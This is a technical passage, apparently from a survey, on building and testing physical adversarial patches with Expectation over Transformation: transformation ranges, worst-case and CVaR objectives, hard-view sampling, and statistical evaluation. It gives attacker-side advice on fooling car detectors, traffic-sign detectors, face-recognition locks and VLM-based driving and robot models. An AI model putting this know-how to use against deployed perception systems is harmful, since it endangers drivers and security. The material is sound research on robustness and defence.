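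To check the renderings, they printed patches, fixed them to seven objects and took about 305 photographs of each. They compared the patches' success rates in these photographs with those in renderings from the same camera positions, and in pictures made by warping the patch and pasting it on, as ordinary EOT code does.

| Distance | Angle | Printed patch | Rendered scene | Pasted patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
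| Under 1 m | Under 15° | 63% | 59% | 50% |
| Under 1 m | 15–45° | 30% | 32% | 58% |
| Under 1 m | Over 45° | 0.2% | 0% | 60% |
| 1–3 m | Under 15° | 61% | 64% | 44% |
| 1–3 m | 15–45° | 49% | 53% | 47% |
| 1–3 m | Over 45° | 67% | 62% | 56% |
| Over 3 m | Under 15° | 25% | 42% | 14% |
| Over 3 m | 15–45° | 20% | 35% | 8% |
| All | All | 45% | 46% | 52% |

The rendered scenes were much closer to reality at short and medium distances, but made the attack look too effective beyond 3 m. Yuan and Zhang therefore base their main conclusions on the nearer views. They attribute the 60% error in the third row to the pasted patch keeping a frontal appearance that a real patch loses at a steep angle. This can't fully explain the error, because at 1 to 3 m the printed patch worked best at angles over 45°. Because there were only seven objects, some rows may reflect particular objects more than the angle.

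They then compared four strengths of EOT, using targeted attacks on classifiers in scenes from CO3D, a collection of objects filmed from all around:

| Setting | None | Weak | Strong | Very strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformed views per step | – | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| Rotation | – | ±5° | ±20° | ±30° |
| Translation, pixels | – | up to 3 | up to 12 | up to 18 |
| Scale | – | 0.95–1.05 | 0.7–1.25 | 0.6–1.4 |
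| Perspective noise | – | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Colour, brightness and contrast factors | – | 0.95–1.05 | 0.75–1.25 | 0.65–1.35 |
| Gamma | – | 0.98–1.02 | 0.8–1.2 | 0.7–1.3 |

All three EOT settings also included cropping, blur, noise, compression and reduced resolution, and these too became more severe from weak to very strong.

Without EOT, the patches almost never worked away from the anchor view. Weak EOT helped slightly. With strong EOT, they worked much more often and over a wider range of distances and angles. Very strong EOT did about as well as strong EOT, and sometimes a little better near the anchor view. Yuan and Zhang published these results as curves, without summary numbers.

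They interpret this as a threshold, where the distribution must be wide enough to match the scene and widening it further brings little. The experiment can't show where the threshold is, because rotation jumps from 5° to 20° between the weak and strong settings. The number of views per step also doubled with each stronger setting, so better gradients may explain part of the improvement from weak to strong. They can't explain why very strong EOT brought no further improvement, since it used the most views. The patches could also change colour freely within their area, apart from some penalties, so a tightly limited perturbation might be weakened more by the very strong setting than these patches were.

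In a separate comparison, geometric transformations alone (cropping, perspective, rotation, translation and scale) did nearly as well as the full set across viewing angles, though the full set worked over a wider range of distances. Using only blur, noise and compression, or only reduced camera resolution, gave success rates close to zero under most conditions.

Yuan and Zhang also moved patches between scenes, for example from a book in one scene to books in others. The success rate dropped almost to the level without any patch. They had optimized each patch on a single photograph, so the distribution contained many views but only one background. Brown and colleagues also averaged over backgrounds, and their patches worked in new scenes.

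### Where the ranges come from

Researchers have no standard distribution of transformations. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Multi-Camera Systems* (2023) mentions several options and refers readers to an overview by Sava, Schulze and colleagues (2022).

Researchers seem to take their ranges from earlier papers. Guesmi, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *DAP*, made patches for T-shirts that hide the wearer from person detectors. They used rotations of up to 20° either way, scales from 0.25 to 1.25, brightness shifts of up to 0.1 and contrast factors from 0.8 to 1.2. *Vision Transformers* (2025), on patches against a newer kind of network, lists the same four ranges. *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (2026) describes an attack on driving models that uses shifts of only 5 pixels and brightness factors from 0.9 to 1.1. A moving car produces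 far larger changes, so EOT with these ranges mainly guards against small misalignments. Readers can therefore tell little from the label "EOT" about which views the perturbation should survive.

Measured ranges are better where they exist. *REAP* (Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2023) gives each of over 14,000 traffic signs in street photographs its own geometric and lighting transformation, so that software can insert a patch realistically. It is a benchmark for attacks and defences, but an attacker could also sample transformations from such a collection. Anyone who does so should set some of the signs aside for testing.

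The shape of the distribution matters as well as its limits. Suppose a camera approaches a sign from 40 m to 10 m, quadrupling the sign's apparent size. If the attacker samples the distance uniformly, half the samples are beyond 25 m, where the sign appears at less than 40% of its final size. If the attacker samples the apparent size uniformly, half the samples are closer than 16 m. Both distributions cover the same range, but they produce different perturbations. Uniform distance is the right choice for a car that moves at constant speed and records frames at a constant rate.

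Most attackers draw each parameter independently, as Athalye and colleagues did in 2018, but real parameters often depend on each other. If a sign stands 3 m to the side of a camera's path and faces along the road, the camera sees it at an angle of about 6° from 30 m away, but 31° from 5 m. Independent draws would include many distant views at 31°, which never occur on this road, and optimizing for them would make the perturbation less effective on the views that do occur. Attackers can avoid this by drawing a position along the road and computing the angle and size from it. In driving scenes, *AdvScene* also found that the ranges of transformations were lopsided, because a car passes a roadside sign on one side only. A distribution symmetric around the frontal view would put half of its samples on the wrong side.

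If an error is constant, the attacker should measure it and correct for it, as Sharif and colleagues did with their printer's colours. The distribution should cover only the errors that remain unpredictable. Athalye and colleagues had to sample their 3D printer's colour errors at random, and they predicted that a more accurate printer, or a more detailed model of its colours, would have allowed smaller perturbations.

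It can also help to split the distribution. *Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks on VLAs via Ancestor VLM Exploitation* attacks robot-control models that each receive pictures from two cameras, one watching the scene and one on the robot's wrist. It optimizes a separate patch for each camera instead of a single patch for both. In the linear model, this avoids averaging over two groups of views that have little in common. This is only possible if the attacker can control which patch each camera sees.

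### Lighting, creases and other effects

Including brightness and contrast should make the optimization only a little harder. Neither moves the pattern, so the gradients under different lighting should mostly be similar. The exceptions are very dark or overexposed pictures, in which pixel values hit the limits of the scale and the pattern disappears.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *CAPGEN*, provide indirect evidence that patches still work after even large colour changes. They took patches that hide people from detectors and replaced the colours with three others, while keeping the pattern. They measured the detectors' mean average precision, which falls as the attack gets stronger. Averaged over six detectors, it was 89.5 without a patch, 81.8 with a plain grey patch and 19.6 with the original patch. With recoloured patches, it was 22.9 for one set of colours and 26.1 for another. When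 the same colours were arranged randomly, it was about 82, so the attack was about as weak as with plain grey. The patches were conspicuous and covered a quarter of each person's bounding box, so the result may not hold for faint perturbations, where a change of colour could be as large as the whole perturbation.

The component tests in *AdvScene* do not show whether lighting terms are useful. None of the reduced versions contained lighting changes alone, and the test scenes kept the light of the original photographs. A patch optimized without brightness changes would have lost nothing in these tests, even if it failed outdoors at dusk.

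Papers use "brightness" and "contrast" for different operations, so anyone copying a lighting range also needs its formula. In the 2026 driving paper, "brightness" multiplies pixel values and "contrast" adds a constant to them, whereas Guesmi and colleagues list brightness as a shift and contrast as a factor.

Flexible surfaces need further transformations. Guesmi and colleagues simulate creases in a T-shirt by choosing a random point and direction and shifting the patch's pixels along that direction, by an amount that depends on each pixel's position relative to the crease. They also tested how extra transformations affect an older kind of patch, which comes from a generator network trained to produce natural-looking pictures. Adding noise, rotation and creases made these patches less effective. The detector's mean average precision rose from 23.4 to 29.8 when they kept the generator close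 to realistic pictures, and from 13.2 to 21.5 when they gave it more freedom. They attribute the loss to the generator's limited range of pictures. But the loss was larger when the generator had more freedom (8.3 points against 6.4), although those patches were still stronger.

More realistic distortions don't always help. *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World: A Survey* (2023) reports on a study in which thin-plate splines, a way of bending an image, made patches meant to fool detectors harder to optimize and in some cases worse, both on screen and in print. It would be reasonable to leave out bending for a metal sign and include it for clothing, then check that it improves results on real fabric.

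### Gradual widening and learned transformations

If a wide distribution gives poor results, there may be no perturbation that works across it, or the optimizer may have failed to find one. Li and colleagues' experiments show the second problem. They got much better results by recolouring finished patches, which were solutions to an easier problem, than by optimizing new patches directly in the same three colours. The recoloured patch scored 22.9, where lower is better, while the direct search ended at 48.0, even though it could in principle have found the recoloured patch.

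The same idea applies to width. *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Face Recognition* (2021) describes a curriculum that brings in difficult variations over three stages. Each variation $i$ receives the weight

$$p_i = 1 - \frac{L_i}{\lambda},$$

where $L_i$ is the attacker's loss on that variation. A small $\lambda$ gives most of the weight to variations that the perturbation already handles well, and a larger one brings the weights closer together. The attack raises $\lambda$ so that the average weight is 0.5 in the first stage, 0.8 in the next and 1 in the last, with 2,000, 2,000 and 3,000 steps. By the last stage all variations count equally, so the final objective is the ordinary EOT average and only the route to it is different. A simpler version is to begin with rotations of up to 5° and extend the range whenever the success rate recovers.

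Attackers can also learn transformations from data. *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision* (2022) suggests training a network on pairs of digital pictures and photographs of their prints, or on video, to reproduce effects such as shadows and brightness changes. The 2023 survey mentions an attack that simulated printing and photography with CycleGAN, a network that translates pictures from one style to another. Learned transformations could capture combinations of effects that an attacker would not think to specify. But the network only learns the effects of the printers, cameras and weather in its training data. Sitawarin and colleagues' results also show that networks trained to imitate a transformation can give poor gradients, even when the attacker knows the real transformation. A sensible compromise is to compute the changes in geometry exactly and learn only the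 changes in colour.

### Reading a plot of success against angle or scale

A plot of the success rate against one transformation parameter, with the range used in optimization marked, shows most mistakes in choosing the width of that range. The plot should extend well beyond the range and include the views that matter when the adversarial example is used.

If the distribution is too narrow, the curve is high in the middle and falls steeply before the edge of the range the attacker needs. Lennon and colleagues' patches trained without roll are an extreme case, as their curve spikes at 0° and is almost zero elsewhere. Widening the distribution should raise the sides of the curve. If it doesn't, the view itself may be the obstacle, as with yaw beyond 60° or a patch only a few pixels wide.

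A distribution that is too wide gives a low, flat success curve, which may extend over angles that will never occur. A difficult target class, a small budget or too few steps would look the same. To check whether width is the cause, the attacker can optimize another perturbation for a narrow range around the most important view, with the same budget and number of steps. If the narrow perturbation succeeds in the centre of its range and the wide one doesn't succeed there, the width is probably to blame. Running the wide optimization for longer will then show whether it only needed more steps. If both perturbations fail, narrowing the distribution won't help.

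Success usually falls as the object gets smaller in the picture, even with a good distribution. Optimizing a second perturbation only for small sizes shows how much is achievable there. If it does much better at those sizes than the perturbation optimized over the full range, the distribution probably contains too few distant views, or the near and far views conflict. If it does no better, the object is too small in the picture for the perturbation budget.

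## Optimizing for the average transformation or for the worst one

A perturbation can do well on average and still fail in the views that matter most. In 2025, Liang and colleagues tested several patterns for hiding cars from the detector YOLOv3, including one from a 2024 method called RAUCA. Averaged over eight camera elevations, from level with the car to 60° above it, the RAUCA pattern lowered the detector's average precision from 90.17% to 13.19%. The pattern worked worst with the camera level with the car, where the detector still scored 38.67%, compared with zero at 60°. The driver of a following car sees the pattern from nearly level.

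EOT's objective lets success from above make up for failure at ground level. If ground-level views are common in use, the simplest remedy is to put more of them in the transformation distribution. The attacker can also keep the same distribution and change how the objective combines the views.

### Between the mean and the maximum

Write $L_t(\hat{x})$ for the attacker's loss under transformation $t$, for instance $-\log P(\hat{y} \mid t(\hat{x}))$, so that lower is better for the attacker. EOT minimizes the mean of this loss, which makes it an average-case objective. A worst-case objective minimizes the highest loss over a set $S$ of allowed transformations:

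$$\min_{\hat{x}} \; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\left[L_t(\hat{x})\right] \qquad \text{or} \qquad \min_{\hat{x}} \; \max_{t \in S} \; L_t(\hat{x}) .$$

The maximum does not depend on how likely each transformation is. Adding a very rare 80° view barely changes the mean, but that view alone can determine the maximum. An attacker who optimizes for the worst case therefore has to choose the limits of $S$ carefully. Gaussian noise has no upper limit, so the attacker has to impose one.

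Several objectives lie between these two. The simplest is a weighted mean, $\sum_i w_i L_i$, with weights that add up to 1. If an opponent chose the weights to make this sum as large as possible, all the weight would go to the worst view, and the sum would equal the maximum. Restricting which weights the opponent can choose gives an objective less extreme than the maximum.

One such restriction caps each weight. With $n$ sampled views and a cap of $1/(qn)$, the opponent's best choice is to spread the weight evenly over the worst fraction $q$ of the views. The result is the mean loss over that fraction, known as the conditional value at risk (CVaR). *Revisiting adversarial training for the worst-performing class* (2023) describes the calculation: sort the losses from highest to lowest and give each one the maximum weight until the weights add up to 1. The same quantity has another form that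 suits gradient methods:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_q = \min_{c} \left\{ c + \frac{1}{q}\, \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\left[\max(L_t - c,\, 0)\right] \right\}.$$

The best cutoff $c$ is the loss that a fraction $q$ of the views exceed, and only those views contribute to the gradient. Setting $q = 1$ gives the ordinary mean, and shrinking it towards zero gives the worst case. CVaR works equally well for an attacker, but researchers have mostly used it to train models, as in *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (2022). *PRBench* (2025), a robustness benchmark, restates the same training objective.

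A soft maximum gives every view some weight, but gives much more to those with high losses:

$$M_\tau = \tau \log\left(\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{L_i/\tau}\right).$$

The gradient of $M_\tau$ weights each view $i$ in proportion to $e^{L_i/\tau}$. $M_\tau$ is close to the mean when the temperature $\tau$ is high and close to the maximum when $\tau$ is low.

These objectives can select very different perturbations when one view is nearly impossible to attack. Suppose there are ten equally likely views, and in the last the object is so far away that no perturbation has much effect. Perturbation C has a loss of 0.2 in each of the first nine views (a target probability of 0.82) and 8.0 in the last. Perturbation D has a loss of 2.0 in each of the first nine (a probability of 0.14) and 7.9 in the last.

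| Objective | C | D | Better for the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.98 | 2.59 | C |
| Mean of the worst 20% | 4.10 | 4.95 | C |
| Soft maximum, $\tau = 5$ | 1.80 | 3.02 | C |
| Soft maximum, $\tau = 1$ | 5.70 | 5.62 | D |
| Maximum | 8.0 | 7.9 | D |

C is clearly the more useful perturbation, but the worst-case objective ranks D higher because D's target probability in the hopeless view is 0.0004, compared with 0.0003 for C. The soft maximum with $\tau = 1$ also ranks D higher, since it gives the hopeless view over 97% of the weight.

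### The choice of loss

The ranking of two perturbations also depends on what the attacker averages. Suppose that, in a targeted attack with three equally likely views, perturbation A gives the target class probabilities of 0.99, 0.99 and 0.30, and perturbation B gives it 0.75, 0.75 and 0.72.

| | A | B | Better for the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean probability | 0.76 | 0.74 | A |
| Mean log-probability | −0.41 | −0.30 | B |
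| Lowest probability | 0.30 | 0.72 | B |

EOT averages log-probabilities, so in a targeted attack it already optimizes partly for the worst case. The gradient of the log-probability with respect to the target's logit is $1 - P(\hat{y})$. For A, this is 0.01 in each of the first two views and 0.70 in the third, so the third view mostly determines the update.

In an untargeted attack, the bias reverses. The attacker maximizes the cross-entropy, $-\log P(y)$, where $y$ is the true class. Suppose one perturbation leaves the true class with probabilities of 0.000001, 0.9 and 0.9 in three views. It fails in two of them, but its mean cross-entropy is 4.7. Another perturbation leaves the true class with 0.05 in every view, and a wrong class with nearly all the rest. It succeeds in every view, but its mean is only 3.0. The attacker's objective is therefore higher for the perturbation that fails in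 two views. For that perturbation, the gradient with respect to the true class's logit has a size of almost 1 in the view where the attack already succeeds, and 0.1 in each of the two where it fails.

A capped margin loss removes most of this bias. It compares the true class's logit $z_y$ with the highest logit among the wrong classes, and stops rewarding the attacker once the wrong class leads by $\kappa$:

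$$L = \max\left(z_y - \max_{i \ne y} z_i, \; -\kappa\right).$$

Once a view's margin passes the cap, its gradient is zero, so only the other views affect how the perturbation changes. The cap has to be low enough to take effect. If the classifier has only two classes, the margins in the example are −13.8, 2.2 and 2.2 for the perturbation that fails twice, and −2.9 in every view for the one that always succeeds. Without a cap, the means are −3.1 and −2.9, so the attacker still picks the perturbation that fails twice. With $\kappa = 2$, the means are 0.8 and −2.0, and the attacker picks the one that always succeeds. Any cap below about 13 would work in this example, but a very low cap leaves little margin for disturbances that the attacker didn't simulate.

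An attacker whose untargeted EOT attack fails in some views should therefore check the loss before switching to a worst-case objective, because capping the loss takes one line of code and needs no search.

### Weights that follow the difficulty

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards A Unified Min-Max Framework for Adversarial Exploration and Robustness*, developed an attack that learns the weights during the optimization. They divide the transformations into $K$ types, such as flips, crops and brightness changes, and give each type its own distribution $p_i$ and weight $w_i$:

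$$\min_{\delta} \; \max_{w} \; \sum_{i=1}^{K} w_i F_i(\delta) - \frac{\gamma}{2} \sum_{i=1}^{K} \left(w_i - \frac{1}{K}\right)^2, \qquad F_i(\delta) = \mathbb{E}_{t \sim p_i}\left[L_t(x + \delta)\right].$$

The weights can't be negative and must add up to 1. The last term penalizes unequal weights, and $\gamma$ sets how strongly.

The effect of $\gamma$ is easiest to see by solving for the weights. As long as none of them reaches zero, the maximum is at

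$$w_i = \frac{1}{K} + \frac{F_i - \bar{F}}{\gamma},$$

where $\bar{F}$ is the mean of the $F_i$. Substituting this back leaves the objective

$$\bar{F} + \frac{1}{2\gamma} \sum_{i=1}^{K} (F_i - \bar{F})^2 .$$

This is EOT's average plus a penalty for doing better on some types than on others. A very large $\gamma$ removes the penalty and leaves EOT with each type weighted equally. As $\gamma$ falls to zero, all the weight moves to the hardest type.

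Wang and colleagues don't solve for the weights at each step. They alternate between two small updates:

1. Keep the weights fixed, take one gradient step on the perturbation, and return it to the budget.
2. Keep the perturbation fixed, raise the weights of the types with high losses, and adjust all the weights so that they add up to 1 again.

The second update uses only the $K$ loss values, so a step takes little more computation than an EOT step over the same types. The attacker can also see from the final weights which types were hardest.

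They tested the method on CIFAR-10, a set of 32 by 32 pixel photographs in ten classes, with untargeted attacks on four small classifiers. Each image had six fixed views: the original, a horizontal flip, a vertical flip, a brightness change, a gamma correction and a central crop. An attack counted as a complete success only if it fooled the classifier in all six.

| Classifier | Accuracy without attack | All six views: EOT | All six views: min-max | Original view: EOT | Original view: min-max |
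|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 55.36% | 55.88% | 60.03% | 89.20% | 87.86% |
| B | 84.18% | 72.21% | 77.43% | 94.51% | 93.78% |
| C | 64.95% | 56.51% | 63.58% | 92.34% | 91.49% |
| D | 74.89% | 61.13% | 67.49% | 92.00% | 90.81% |

Wang and colleagues report an average gain of 9.39% relative to EOT's success rate, or 5.7 percentage points. As expected from a worst-case objective, success on the original image fell slightly for all four classifiers, while success on the horizontal flip, the hardest view for most of them, rose by 3 to 7 points.

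The success rates are probably too high. They equal 100% minus the classifier's accuracy, and classifier A misclassifies nearly half of all images without any attack. The result for B is the most informative because B makes the fewest errors on unattacked images.

Success averaged over the six views also rose for every classifier, for example from 85.05% to 85.65% for A. EOT can do worse on this average because it minimizes the average loss, not the failure rate. The loss here was a margin capped at $\kappa = 50$. A cap that high would rarely take effect, so EOT could keep lowering the loss in views where the attack already succeeded. Part of the min-max method's advantage may therefore come from correcting this bias in the loss, and EOT with a lower cap might have closed some of the gap.

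The gains were smaller when the transformations were random, as they usually are in EOT. With random crops, and with flips and brightness changes applied 80% of the time, the rate of complete success rose by 2.6 points on average, a relative gain of 4.31%. The method also takes the worst case only across types of transformation and still averages within each type. Rotation could therefore get little extra weight even if a perturbation failed at 20°, as long as it worked at most other angles.

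Wang and colleagues used the same method for two other problems, and the results show when favouring the hardest cases helps. When they attacked four classifiers of handwritten digits with one perturbation, the attack fooled all four on 48.17% of images with equal weights and on 90.16% with learned weights. Two of the classifiers were much harder to fool than the others, and the attack could improve on those while losing only a little success on the easy ones. They also attacked ten digit images at once with one perturbation. On one network, learned weights raised the share of groups in which all ten images fooled the classifier from 2.10% to 4.30%, but lowered success on individual images from 65.79% to 43.54%. The attack could not make all ten images succeed in nearly any group, and trying to do so made it fail on many images that would otherwise have fooled the classifier.

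### Searching for harmful transformations

Learned weights help only with transformations that the attacker has already listed or sampled. Miao, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *Isometric 3D Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, search for the harmful ones. Their method, maxima over transformation (MaxOT), replaces EOT's random draws with a set $T^*$ of transformations that the current adversarial example handles badly:

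$$\max_{T^* \subset T} \; \mathbb{E}_{t \in T^*}\left[L_t\right].$$

They use a set because the loss has many local maxima as the transformation varies. If the attacker found only one harmful rotation and fixed it, the example might remain weak at several others. The formula doesn't itself require variety, since a set containing only the worst transformation would have the highest mean. The variety comes from the search procedure, which finds the members of $T^*$ one at a time:

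1. Fit a statistical model, a Gaussian process, to the losses of all the transformations tried so far. It predicts the loss of untried transformations and how uncertain each prediction is.
2. Choose a starting point that has a good chance of exceeding the highest loss found so far, either because the predicted loss is high or because the prediction is uncertain.
3. Adjust the transformation's parameters, such as its angles, by gradient ascent on the loss.
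4. Add the result to $T^*$, add the new measurements to the model's data, and repeat until the set is large enough.

The attacker then updates the adversarial example on the mean loss over $T^*$.

Miao and colleagues attacked classifiers of point clouds, which represent an object as a set of points on its surface. The optimizer therefore changed the object's shape instead of its texture. Miao and colleagues used only targeted attacks and compared the methods under rotations.

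| Classifier | EOT | MaxOT with random starting points | Full MaxOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 76.20% | 80.59% | 82.50% |
| PointNet++ | 74.28% | 81.09% | 84.14% |
| DGCNN | 65.72% | 70.25% | 72.40% |

All three methods changed the shapes by almost the same amount, so MaxOT's advantage did not come from distorting the objects more. About 70% of its advantage over EOT remained with random starting points, so an attacker can get most of the benefit from gradient ascent without fitting a Gaussian process.

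Miao and colleagues also 3D-printed 50 objects from each method, scanned them and gave the scans to PointNet. The success rate was 72.36% with EOT and 80.12% with MaxOT. This agrees with the simulated results, but the difference is only about four objects out of 50, which is weak evidence by itself. They compared matching objects from the two methods, so chance is a less likely explanation than it would be with unrelated samples.

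They call MaxOT more efficient because it reached a higher success rate in fewer iterations, but each iteration takes more computation. If the attacker looks for ten transformations and takes ten gradient steps towards each, the search adds about 100 passes through the network before the adversarial example changes. EOT could use those passes to average over 100 more random transformations or to take more steps, so a comparison at equal computation would be fairer.

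Hard transformations can also make the perturbation work better on other networks. Zhang, Qiao and colleagues (2020), in *Defense-guided Transferable Adversarial Attacks*, compared random rotations, translations and changes of scale with values chosen at each step to be hardest for the attacker. They made perturbations on each of three ImageNet classifiers and tested them on five others. With all three kinds of transformation, the hard values did better than the random ones in all 15 combinations, by 2.3 percentage points on average. Success on the source classifiers fell by 0.4 to 2.7 points.

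### Hard views in recent work

Plain averaging is still common. In 2026, *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* averaged the loss over five transformed samples for each candidate patch, and *Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks on VLAs via Ancestor VLM Exploitation* also used a plain mean.

In *R-PGA*, Lou, Liang and colleagues (2026) make the most detailed recent case against optimizing for the average. They optimized patterns for cars and found that three earlier EOT-based methods failed at similar combinations of camera height and direction. They attribute this to the car's shape and to the parts of it that the pattern doesn't cover. They think gradients from easy views dominate the early steps, and the optimizer settles on a pattern that never works in the hard views. They also reject a direct search for the worst view, because rendering the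 car many times at each step would take too long, and a short search might miss the worst view.

They instead track which views have been hard. They divide the range of camera positions and lighting into bins and keep a difficulty score $s_i$ for each bin. Each time they visit a bin, they set its score to the average of the old score and the current loss. They then draw bins with probability proportional to $e^{s_i/\tau}$, with $\tau = 1$. The expected gradient would equal the gradient of the soft maximum if the scores equalled the current losses, but the scores are running averages, so the match is only approximate.

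All scores start at 10, so the sampler is much more likely to choose bins it has not yet visited, and it covers the whole range early on. How often it chooses hard views later depends on the scale of the loss. The loss is the detector's confidence in the car, which lies between 0 and 1 for a single image. With scores in that range, the sampler would eventually choose the hardest bin at most $e \approx 2.7$ times as often as the easiest, which is much closer to EOT than to a worst-case attack. If each score is instead the total over a batch of eight images, the ratio could be far larger.

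Lou and colleagues tested the method with and without this sampling on 4,320 simulated images covering six kinds of weather, four distances, ten camera heights and all directions. The sampling lowered the average precision over six detectors from 9.68% to 6.77%. For YOLOv3, the detector they had optimized against, average precision fell from 6.45% to 2.27%.

This is good evidence that sampling hard views more often can improve the attack, but it doesn't show that the worst views improved, because both figures are averages. Lou and colleagues show that their loss varies less between views than in earlier methods, but those methods also used different renderers and lighting. The improvement in the average suggests that EOT's optimizer had not reached the best average, as Lou and colleagues' explanation implies. An earlier attack on face recognition did the opposite, giving most of the weight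 to easy variations at first. No experiment has compared the two strategies on the same problem, so it is unclear whether an attacker should begin with hard views or easy ones.

### Choosing an objective

The average-case objective is the natural choice for estimating how often a perturbation would fool a model in ordinary use, provided that the distribution matches that use. It also takes the least compute, because every sampled view contributes to the gradient and no search is necessary. If the attacker wants to fool other drivers' cars, the RAUCA pattern's weakness at ground level is a reason to sample more low views, but not to give equal importance to every elevation up to 60°.

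A claim that a perturbation works "at every angle" calls for a worst-case objective, so the attacker has to find the worst angle. A fine grid can cover one or two parameters. With many parameters, random sampling is good at finding bad views but not the very worst. About 300 draws give a 95% chance of including at least one of the worst 1% of views, but they could all miss a failure that occurs only in a narrow range. Gradient ascent can miss it too, by stopping at a local maximum. The attacker should first remove views in which no perturbation could work, or the optimizer will behave as it did with perturbations C and D. To find such views, the attacker can optimize a separate perturbation for each suspect view. If that fails with the same budget, probably no perturbation within that budget would work for that view.

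The mean loss over the worst fraction of views is often the better compromise, because the attacker can use it to state a goal directly. If the mean loss over the worst tenth of views is below $\log 2 \approx 0.69$, the target class has a probability above one half in at least 90% of views, so adversariality is at least 90%. A low mean over all views is a much weaker guarantee, since a mean loss of 0.30 is compatible with a target probability of one half or less in up to 43% of views.

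The disadvantage is that the gradient is noisy. With ten views per step and $q = 0.1$, it comes from a single view, and in 35% of steps the sample contains none of the true worst tenth. The attacker can reduce the noise with little extra compute by evaluating the loss for, say, 40 views and calculating the gradient for only the worst four. Hopeless views also still take up some of the gradient, and they take up all of it if they make up more than a fraction $q$ of the views.

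Some attacks need to succeed in only a fraction of views, so they require neither a good average nor a good worst case. Lu and colleagues proposed that a car should take a majority vote over recent frames. An attacker then needs to fool the car in slightly more than half of the frames, and gains nothing from fooling it in the rest. A capped loss suits this goal better than a worst-case objective, which would concentrate on the hardest frames. Someone trying to unlock a door with face recognition may need only one good frame, and can hold still at the best angle. EOT over a wide range of angles would waste perturbation budget here, and a narrow distribution around one pose would work better.

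## Testing whether a perturbation holds up outside the optimization

An optimizer fits a perturbation to the transformations it samples, so success on those same samples is weak evidence that the perturbation will work elsewhere. A tester can learn more by starting with new samples and moving step by step towards real conditions of use. The first five tests below need only a computer, and a perturbation that fails the first isn't worth printing.

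1. Freeze the perturbation, draw about 1,000 new transformations from the distribution used in the optimization, and measure adversariality on them. Use the real transformations, not the smooth substitutes that supplied the gradients. A large drop means that the perturbation had fitted particular samples.
2. Draw from a wider distribution and from a shifted one, for instance with rotations up to twice the original limit, darker scenes, or backgrounds that the optimizer never used. Report each score separately.
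3. Plot success against each parameter while drawing the others at random. If the tester fixes the others at favourable values, the plot will miss bad combinations, such as a view that is both distant and oblique. With 100 draws at each angle, every point has a margin of up to ten percentage points either way.
4. Repeat the tests on two controls, the unperturbed object and a random pattern of the same size and strength. The unperturbed object gives the model's ordinary error rate. The random pattern shows how much of the effect comes from merely covering or cluttering the object.
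5. Try models that played no part in the optimization.
6. Print the perturbation and photograph it. Before starting, write down the distances, angles, lighting, number of photographs and definition of success, and photograph the controls from the same positions. Without a plan, it is tempting to move the camera until the attack works, or to discard blurred pictures only when it fails.

Anyone who chooses between several perturbations needs to test the chosen one on a final set of draws that were not used to make the choice. If 20 perturbations all have a true success rate of 70% and the tester tries each one on 50 draws, the best will score around 82% by luck. On new draws, it will score around 70%.

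### Sampling error and the worst view

If a perturbation succeeds in a share $\hat{p}$ of $n$ independent random trials, Wilson's formula gives an approximate 95% interval for its true success rate:

$$\frac{\hat{p} + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96 .$$

The printed turtle's 82 successes in 100 photographs give a 95% interval of 73% to 88% for its true success rate. Measuring a rate of about 80% to within five percentage points takes roughly 250 photographs. The turtle's viewpoints were also picked by hand, and no formula can correct for that. A tester can avoid this by generating random distances and angles beforehand and marking them on the floor.

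If a perturbation never fails in testing, the tester can still put an upper bound on its failure rate $p$. The chance of seeing no failures in $n$ random draws is $(1-p)^n$, which drops to 5% when $p$ is about $3/n$. With 1,000 draws and no failures, the failure rate is below about 0.3%, with 95% confidence. This doesn't guarantee that the perturbation works from the worst view. If it fails over a third of a degree in a full turn, 1,000 random angles will all miss that gap about 40% of the time. Ruling out such a gap requires a proof that covers the whole range of angles.

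Video frames are rarely independent, because neighbouring frames look almost the same. If each drive supplies $m$ frames and the outcomes within a drive have a correlation of $\rho$, then $n$ frames carry about as much information as

$$\frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With 400 frames from ten drives and $\rho = 0.5$, that is about 20. For a success rate of 82%, the margin grows from about 4 points either way to about 17. It is often simplest to treat each drive as one trial.

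### Simulated signs compared with street photographs

The computer tests can mislead if the simulated transformations are too easy. Hingun and colleagues measured how much this matters by comparing *REAP*, the benchmark of over 14,000 traffic signs in street photographs, with the kind of test common in earlier work, in which software pastes a clean drawing of a sign onto a random background and rotates it by up to 15°. They counted success only among signs that the detector found without a patch, much as the destruction rate counts only adversarial examples that worked before the transformation.

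| Detector | Patch | Success on synthetic signs | Success in street photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 10 × 10 inches | 73.1% | 39.2% |
| Faster R-CNN | Two of 10 × 20 inches | 99.6% | 82.0% |
| DINO | 10 × 10 inches | 56.9% | 28.0% |
| DINO | Two of 10 × 20 inches | 96.4% | 83.5% |
| YOLOF, trained on patched signs | 10 × 10 inches | 73.4% | 12.7% |
| YOLOF, trained on patched signs | Two of 10 × 20 inches | 98.9% | 64.3% |

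The success rate was higher in the synthetic test than in the street test for all 18 combinations of detector and patch size. Testers can't correct for this by subtracting a fixed amount, because the sign shapes that were easiest to attack in one test were often not the easiest in the other. Some of the difference may come from the optimization, since Hingun and colleagues made the patches for the synthetic test on synthetic signs and those for the street test on real photographs.

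Lighting mattered more than geometry. Pasting patches into the street photographs without adjusting brightness and contrast raised the attack's success rate by 23 points for YOLOF and 14 for Faster R-CNN. A patch at full digital contrast is much stronger than the same patch printed and hung in a dull street. Adding random colour changes to the optimization hardly helped the attack, though. Faster R-CNN missed 15.4% of patched signs without them and 15.5% to 16.1% with them. Realistic lighting can therefore be essential in the test even when varying colour during optimization makes little difference.

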